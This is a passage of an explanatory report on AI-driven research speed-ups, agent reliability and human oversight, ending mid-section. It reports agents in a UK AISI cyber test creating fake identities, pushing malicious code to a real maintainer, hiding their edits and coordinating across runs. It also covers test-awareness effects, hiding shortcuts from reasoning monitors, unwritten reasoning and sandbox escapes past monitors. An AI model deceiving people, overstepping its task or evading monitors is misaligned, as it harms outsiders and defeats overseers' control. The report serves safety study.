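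If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one input to progress. Cotra calculates this speedup in steps.

Capability grows with computing power and with better methods, which let a company get more out of each computer. AI has not made the supply of computers grow faster, so better methods have to provide all of the extra progress. If methods had accounted for half of the earlier growth, they would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they had accounted for two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

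To find better methods, researchers need both labour and computers on which to try their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

$$\text{rate of improvement}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{computing power for experiments}}$$

If computing power is fixed, labour has to grow ninefold to triple the rate of progress, and fourfold to double it. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

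The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and people are poor judges of how long work would have taken them without help. The result also depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour counted for two thirds and computing power for one third, a doubling would need less than a threefold increase in labour instead of a fourfold one, and a tripling would need about a fivefold increase instead of a ninefold one.

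In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. That condition is demanding because agents readily produce code that nobody needed, and others at METR disagree with him.

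Anthropic also publishes the share of its research and development that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and longer tasks count for more. Claude supplies some of the ratings itself. The figure measures a share of all work, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which measures how often delegated tasks succeed.

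### Naam's argument that real horizons are short

Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI has released and that Google publishes with its Gemini 4 Argon model. People who extend METR's trend using benchmark scores estimate that the best model had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google. By those ratios, OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that take about nine.

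Part of the gap arises because these employees were using a different model from the best one on the market. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. They are 111 and 114 against the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development within three years. Naam blames the benchmarks for leaving out the messiness of real work. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implies.

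OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's S-curve has two adjustable numbers, and OpenAI gives two success rates for each month, so one curve fits each month's rates exactly. Counting two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours gives the following horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
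| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's and hardly grew, as he says. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's trend. So whether progress inside OpenAI looks stalled or only a little slower than METR's trend depends on the success rate used. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks used to calculate them.

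A working week is about 18 times as long as even the 50% horizon. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish week-long tasks on tests like METR's. Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as a description of office work, and METR also warns against doing so.

His post discusses three objections. One is that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for an analysis of data that the agent has no permission to open. METR makes sure its tasks have solutions, but real requests may not. If a fifth of them are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80%, so its 80% horizon doesn't measure its ability.

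If a third of OpenAI's requests were impossible, whatever their length, the October figures would fit an agent with a 50% horizon of about six hours on the other two thirds, and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half instead of 16 minutes. A third seems high, and OpenAI could find the true share by having people attempt a sample of the failed requests. Until somebody does, the 80% figure may reflect impossible requests as much as the agents' ability.

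Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which would explain why METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic while Naam found short horizons at the other two. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this, because the company hasn't published comparable success rates, and Naam calls its redactions irresponsible. A lead also seems unlikely to explain much of the gap. OpenAI's newest model roughly ties with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, and a lead of a few months couldn't account for the difference between 12 minutes and 26 hours.

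The last objection is that the 26.7-hour figure was converted from an index of benchmarks, because METR's suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An error in the conversion would enlarge the gap even if the original measurements were sound. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), the forecasters whom Naam criticises, wrote in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from horizons had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what horizon would amount to a fully automated programmer. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, so Naam's figures weaken the horizon forecasts more than the current one.

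Short horizons are also compatible with much faster research. Take a three-hour task on which an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and suppose that a researcher needs 15 minutes to write the request and judge the result. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends on average

$$0.25 + 0.54\times 3 \approx 1.9\ \text{hours}$$

instead of three, which makes her about 1.6 times as fast. She gains more if a single correction rescues a failed attempt, and more again if she runs four agents at once, as over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers do at their daily peak. All of this depends on her noticing the failures. An agent with a 12-minute horizon at 80% can speed up research a good deal, but nobody could leave it to do the research alone.

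### A forecast of automated research in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, takes METR's estimate as a sign that automation is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

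This was a large revision. Before METR's report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, in March 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a far more capable system before then.

Their reasoning starts from the factor of 1.7 calculated above. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up progress by that much five months later than it did at Anthropic, according to METR's estimate. If the speed-up continues to compound, the rest of the scenario should also happen early.

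The argument depends heavily on one company's redacted data. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Other measurements showed slower progress than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on its quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to 75% in July.

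In the OpenAI survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team for agents, but the remaining 60% would still direct and correct those agents. A superhuman researcher would have to replace those people too. OpenAI's own staff find agents weakest at this directing and correcting, and METR's measure, which covers well-specified tasks, doesn't show how fast they are improving at it. The 2027 forecast could be about right if agents' research judgment improves along with their other abilities, but it is much too early if they need several years to acquire that judgment.

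### The decisions people keep, and signs that they are giving them up

OpenAI says people still decide what its researchers work on, which ideas and results they follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The evidence for each of these claims is uneven.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction. But the amount of text is a poor measure of how much agents influence planning, because an agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence. The source of the ideas is better evidence. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge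 over AI in ideas.

When an agent proposes ideas, people still make the decision as long as someone chooses among them. A company could record who proposed each large experiment, which alternatives were considered, and how often a person overruled the agent's ranking. If overruling became rare, either the agents would have become very good at ranking experiments or the researchers would have stopped thinking about the choice.

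The same ambiguity affects the decision to trust a result. Earlier tests showed that people approve most of what an agent shows them, so their approval is weak evidence that they checked the work. The share of findings that enter a main training run before anyone has read the underlying analysis would be better evidence. A laboratory could also test its reviewers by occasionally adding a flawed analysis to the queue, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands, and recording whether they catch it.

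The decision to pause is the best documented, because OpenAI made it in July. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training on July 20 and paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 7, it tightened restrictions on Astra after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed machines, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

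People at OpenAI have stopped work on a particular model, but slowing research as a whole is harder because idle computers are expensive and researchers always have more experiments to run. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and has published Anthropic's figures, but warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay below the limit while later training made its agents much better at research.

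The clearest sign that people had handed over decisions about scaling and release would be an agent with the authority to start a large training run or release a new model by itself. Anthropic proposes to publish how it allocates computing power and how well it oversees its agents' actions, and plans to give outside evaluators access to check. In an Anthropic example retold by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Outside evaluators with access to the logs could count how often Claude still asks before deploying and measure how long the engineer takes to answer.

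## When an unsupervised agent did harm: the UK test of July 2026 and what monitoring can see

Counting how often an agent asks permission gives little information about what it does without asking. In July 2026, agents in a British cybersecurity test tried to deceive real people for up to three days before the testers noticed. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, described the events a week later. It found no evidence that they caused real-world harm. But strangers had to deal with fake identities and malicious code, and an attack on a public software project failed only because people were careful.

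### The task and the limits that were off

UK AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the agent was deliberately given open internet access and run without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into generally available models such as Fable 5. UK AISI wanted to know what the model could do for a capable attacker, who would have internet access too. The agents also needed the internet to download tools.

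Nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. UK AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. Its sandbox stayed in place and no agent tried to break out of it, but it allowed internet traffic by design.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This may have pushed it towards more extreme methods, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also went beyond the task in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

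UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

### What the agent did to the project

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. It picked a public GitHub project unrelated to the test, looked up its maintainers, and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's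 *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to use the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. The testers had meant each run to be separate, but what the agents left on a public website connected them, so ending one run would not have ended the activity.

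### Who could have stopped it

A person could have intervened at several stages of this task. When setting the goal, the testers could have added one line that put real people and outside projects off limits. They could also have asked to see a plan before the agent started, but the agent may have thought of the attack only after other approaches had failed, so the plan might not have mentioned it.

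No one could have approved every action in 122 long runs, but the harness could have required a person's approval before an agent opened an account or published anything on a real website. An agent solving a puzzle on a simulated network rarely needs to do either, so there would have been few requests, each unusual enough to deserve attention.

The testers could have interrupted the run at any time, but nobody was watching for this kind of behaviour. The agents' unsanctioned activity started on July 25. On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Almost all of the delay in stopping the agents was therefore in detecting the activity. Staff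 found out because of the network the agent used, and an agent that had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

The only human check that worked came from the maintainer, who had never agreed to supervise the agent and didn't know a test was under way. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

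### Does it matter that the safeguards were off?

UK AISI partly accepts the objection that it removed the safeguards and then found the model unsafe. It writes that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", that it saw few events under very specific conditions, and that nothing clearly indicates similar activity outside testing. The incident therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an office agent would behave this way.

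But one of the missing safeguards is also missing for some real users. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers to invited organisations for defensive security work. Internet access is not unusual for an agent either. And the missing classifiers explain why nothing blocked the attack, but not why the model deceived a stranger to finish an exercise.

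The testers' setup has let agents reach real systems in other tests too. A configuration mistake made another UK AISI evaluation impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own testing systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a third party mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so their behaviour was much more excusable than Mythos 5's in the British test.

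### Replaying the moment before the attack

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, clearer information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident at UK AISI.

The researchers started from the harness's summary of the run until just before the agent submitted its malicious change. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim", so it carried the agent's mistake from one stretch of the run to the next. The researchers replaced those words with neutral descriptions and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 resumed the task from this edited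 summary for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the result of every tool call, so nothing reached the outside world. Separately, the researchers gave Mythos 5 the same summary and asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four pieces of information added, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and outside the task more often than not. With all 16, it still continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs.

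The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. The model continued the attack in three of 25 runs. The prohibition prevented most of the attacks that facts about the victim had not prevented, so the instruction the testers left out in July might well have made a large difference. Three failures in 25 is still far too many to rely on such an instruction alone, though one in the user's own request might have more effect than one in a summary.

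Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never continued. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

These replays suggest that an agent can correctly say that what it is doing is unsafe and then continue anyway. A supervisor who tries to save time by asking about safety only now and then may therefore not prevent harm.

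### Reasons that all pointed one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at how the models justified themselves. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it treated a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the target was staged in 90% of its responses. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude. Other arguments were circular, such as the claim that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route through this project had to be part of it.

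The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model accepts the conclusion that lets it continue the task, despite the evidence.

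Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the cause is training that rewards finished tasks. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, which is how DeepSeek's model learned to check its work. If an attempt succeeds because the model's reasoning wrongly justified a forbidden route as allowed, training strengthens that kind of reasoning too. The researchers call their evidence for this indirect because they had no access to details of how the companies train their models.

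### How newer models behaved

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 other simulated security challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
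| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. In the replays, however, Mythos 5.1 frequently continued an attack that was already under way, though it almost never got as far as delivering malicious code in these challenges. Opus 5.5 neither continued the attacks nor delivered malicious code.

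The improvement is still the best evidence that the July incident isn't typical of current agents, but it holds only for Anthropic's models. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as they became more capable. Part of that rise may reflect greater ability. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles. A model that holds back because it can't create an account will stop holding back once it can. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, mostly held back because they judged the attack harmful or outside the task.

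The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three quarters of its runs ran out of context before their planned end. Even so, the gap between 8% and 60% is a problem for anyone who relies on pre-release tests, because Anthropic had used such tests to judge Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in alignment.

### Models that suspect a test

Another possible explanation for the Claude models' improvement is that they became better at noticing when someone is testing their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs on the 100 challenges, and the later Claude models did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test made the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently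 attribute the improvement to better alignment, because models that suspect an alignment test generally don't attack.

When the researchers asked the models afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 said in 45% of its answers that it was at least partly an alignment test. The newer Claude models recognised this much more often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview considered that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. That figure comes from a different test, so it can't be compared directly with Mythos 5's 2%.

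Suspicion matters because a test is supposed to predict what an agent does when nobody is testing it. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. The rate of bad behaviour that testers see is then

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_{\text{suspicious}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unsuspecting}}$$

Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested but misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 90% of test runs, testers will see bad behaviour in 5% of runs (10% × 50%). In real work, where it has little reason to suspect a test, the rate could approach 50%.

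Nobody has shown that any current model behaves well only when it suspects a test. Considering that something may be a test is also weaker than believing it, and a model with good habits would behave well both in tests and in real work. But if the model is nearly always suspicious during a test, a low score can't rule out worse behavior in real work. To rule that out, testers need scenarios that the model can't tell from real work, or records of what it does in real work.

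A test can exaggerate the danger, because a model may be more willing to attack people and websites that it judges to be fake. In 89% of its runs on the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% figure may therefore overstate what it would do to a real project, although even a simulated attack broke the rules of its task.

Testers can't simply discount bad behaviour by a model that believes its situation isn't real, because models sometimes believe this when it is false. Mythos 5 believed it about a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for this kind of awareness in the company's internal use, where the work was real. That is only about one case in 130, but a large company's agents handle a great many cases. The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as evidence about the model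 even when the model says the situation isn't real.

### Monitoring in place of approval

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes from Mythos Preview that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It wants more emphasis on gradual release, live usage data and incident handling. Companies that have stopped asking people to approve each action already rely on similar measures. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review when it detects a problem.

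The monitor is now often another language model. It may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The reasoning can show a purpose that a single action does not. For example, opening a GitHub account looks innocent, but a note in the reasoning that the account will pose as a second reviewer reveals the deception before any harm is done. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the July incident at all without reading the model's reasoning.

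A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept its mistakes, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. If an agent mistakenly writes that its target is part of the exercise, a monitor that accepts this will treat the action as a legitimate step in the task. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor, which reviews records after the fact, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made them look acceptable.

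A monitor also cannot rely on the agent to express doubts. In the replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the agent attacked, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### What happens when training punishes the reasoning

When a model's reasoning shows that it plans to cheat, a developer may want to penalise any mention of shortcuts in that reasoning during training. This can teach the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

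A simplified example shows why. Suppose a passed task earns one point, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. Training then subtracts half a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average score before the penalty | Average score after it |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 |
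| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 | 1 |

Before the penalty, the model can mention the shortcut without lowering its score. Once the penalty is in place, it scores best by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it. A larger penalty would not change that, because it would still not apply to a shortcut the model doesn't mention. The model doesn't need to plan to hide anything, because training favours whatever text scores best, and that text now leaves the shortcut out.

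A monitor that read this model's reasoning would report a large improvement, although the model took as many shortcuts as before. It is safer not to penalise alarming passages in the reasoning and to fix the behaviour itself, for instance by making the shortcut fail the task. The reasoning may still be incomplete, because in the example, even before there was any penalty, a shortcut scored just as well when the reasoning didn't mention it.

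### When there is less to read

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that models are losing some of the properties that let monitors catch them. For example, they can now do more reasoning without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, summarises the figures that UK AISI published in December. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. If a plan were simple enough for a model to work out this way, a monitor would have no written reasoning to read.

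Recent models were also better than older ones at keeping a particular subject out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. They still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone monitoring a long task. UK AISI has no figures on how often models leave a subject out without being told to. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, which is another reason good behaviour in a test may not carry over to unsupervised work.

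A monitor can instead ignore an agent's reasoning and judge only its actions. Auto mode's classifier, which blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, works this way, so an agent can't persuade it. But UK AISI found that such monitors are also becoming easier to evade. It had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unnamed newer model did so in 32%.

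Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of the total. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. These results are compatible with the low rates of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on the 100 challenges, which measured how often a model overstepped its task unasked. The sandbox test measured how well a model could escape when told to try. A model can be much less inclined to escape than its predecessor and still be much better at it. Developers who rely on that lower inclination are relying on test results that the models' suspicion of being tested may have distorted.

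The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. This is a good argument for combining monitoring with strict limits. An agent may eventually escape a strong sandbox, but it has to take more steps to do so, and each step is another chance to detect the escape.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring during tests, and changed how it designs them. It resumed most of its evaluations around the beginning of October. Testers now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which was the default in July.

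## What laws and published principles say people must still decide

After the July incident, UK AISI chose for itself which controls to bring back. Companies that use AI for hiring or lending in the EU will have less choice, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Lawmakers wrote the article before agents were widely used, and it settles few of the questions agents raise.

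### Which systems the law covers, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice.

The agent that repaired auth.ts meets neither condition, however long it runs unattended. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk even if a recruiter reads everything it produces. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May and that they are not strictly binding. High-risk systems must have human oversight, and according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft says that having it doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class.

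The EU's AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems in general apply to agents, and describes the Commission's thinking about them as "only preliminary".

Companies had expected the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late.

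| High-risk system | When the oversight rules apply |
|---|---|
| Intended for one of the eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated product or safety component | 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before its date above | only after a significant change in its design |
| Intended for public authorities, even if already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The exemption for older systems could matter a lot for agents, because vendors replace the underlying model every few months and a regulator may or may not count that as a significant change in design.

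### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The recruiter in charge of the screening agent must therefore be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its scores correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any result, and to bring the agent to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

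She must be *able* to do all of these things. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article doesn't require a person to be present, only that a person can override the system. It therefore doesn't generally require human checkpoints, because a stop button isn't a checkpoint. A provider may still need to add checkpoints, because the oversight has to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

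The article requires human confirmation in one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from it.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a weak remedy, because a recruiter who has to confirm 400 recommendations before lunch may skim them even though she knows she is doing it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware is hard to enforce, and that the law concentrates on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. In the recruiter's case,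 for example, the employer decides how many recommendations she has to confirm.

The Act requires less of deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. But *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act doesn't clearly require them to implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. A provider could build an excellent review screen, and the deployer could then assign one trained person to watch it alongside ten other tasks.

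### An agent that acts every second

Suppose the screening agent takes one action a second, such as opening an application, scoring it, updating a record or writing to a candidate. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each action, approving them all would take 30 people working without a break. They would soon approve actions out of habit, as users did with Claude Code's permission prompts. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says that sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose".

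A recruiter who only watches the agent can stop it at once, but if she takes five minutes to notice a problem, it has already taken 300 actions. Stopping it may not leave things in a safe state if it has sent rejections to half of the candidates. She can reverse a rejection while the job is open, but not once someone else has started work. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that it is naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

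Compliance is still possible. The agent could score applications on its own but hold every rejection as a draft until a person has reviewed it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes such a pause before high-risk actions as a direct way to implement the article. If one action in a hundred needed a decision, the recruiter would get 36 requests an hour and spend 18 minutes on them. The difficulty is choosing which actions to hold for review.

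*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that Article 14 in effect requires this choice for each action, and that no existing enforcement software can make it. Such software can block forbidden actions but can't ensure that the right person makes an informed judgment about a permitted one. The paper also warns that language models learn from text full of people and organisations evading oversight, so an agent might evade it too, even when its instructions clearly forbid this. That risk is a good reason to keep the stop control out of the agent's reach.

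Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose software that would help decide which of an agent's actions need human review. Before each action, it checks the agent's access rights, rules signed by the agent's owner, and the receiving website's description of what the action does and whether anyone can undo it. Each produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the software applies the strictest one. For instance, an agent's access rights might let it issue refunds up to a certain sum, while its owner's rules require a manager to review a particular refund. The manager's approval can't override the access rights. Afterwards, a signed record shows which version of each rule applied.

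Kaul and colleagues don't claim that their system protects against prompt injection. It also depends on the owner having written a rule that covers the case. It can make an agent wait for a manager's approval, but it can't ensure that the manager thinks about the request before approving it.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus offers a more general way to choose which decisions to leave to people. It is a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, including AI companies, government safety institutes and universities, and it followed a conference in Singapore in May. A companion report sets out ten non-binding principles for managing agents, the last of which is human oversight.

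The principle assumes that people can't approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. People should decide at defined points, chosen by how risky and sensitive an action is and whether it can be reversed. Elsewhere they can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help. The report cites Singapore's guidance for companies, which lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. For the screening agent, a rejection email is high-stakes and hard to take back, unlike a score in a draft record.

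The permissions can change over time. The developer relaxes the approval requirements only as the agent proves reliable.

Earning it takes more human work than one might expect from the principle. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one action in 1,000, someone has to check about 3,000 independent actions and find no errors. The screening agent produces that many in 50 minutes, but checking them at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours. That is practical once, but a new model or a new kind of task makes the old record less relevant, and someone may have to check another 3,000. For an error rate of one in 100,000, which a company might want for large payments, someone would have to check about 300,000 actions, which would take 2,500 hours.

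### Separate scales for capability and permission

An agent's record shows what it can do, but its owner still has to decide how much to let it do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates capability and permission on separate five-point scales. Zheng, Dong and colleagues work at the oil company ExxonMobil and apply the scales to agents in use there.

One of these agents looks for gaps in drilling sensor data, searches logs for the cause, and starts jobs that fill in the missing data. The capability scale runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation. The agent consists of several specialised agents that each reach C3, meaning they can complete a task a person has defined. Together they reach C4, because they can take a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" and plan the steps.

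The agent's capability determines the highest permission level it can have. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. The table applies the five permission levels to this agent. Zheng and colleagues discuss the agent at A2, A3 and A4, and the A1 and A5 examples are hypothetical.

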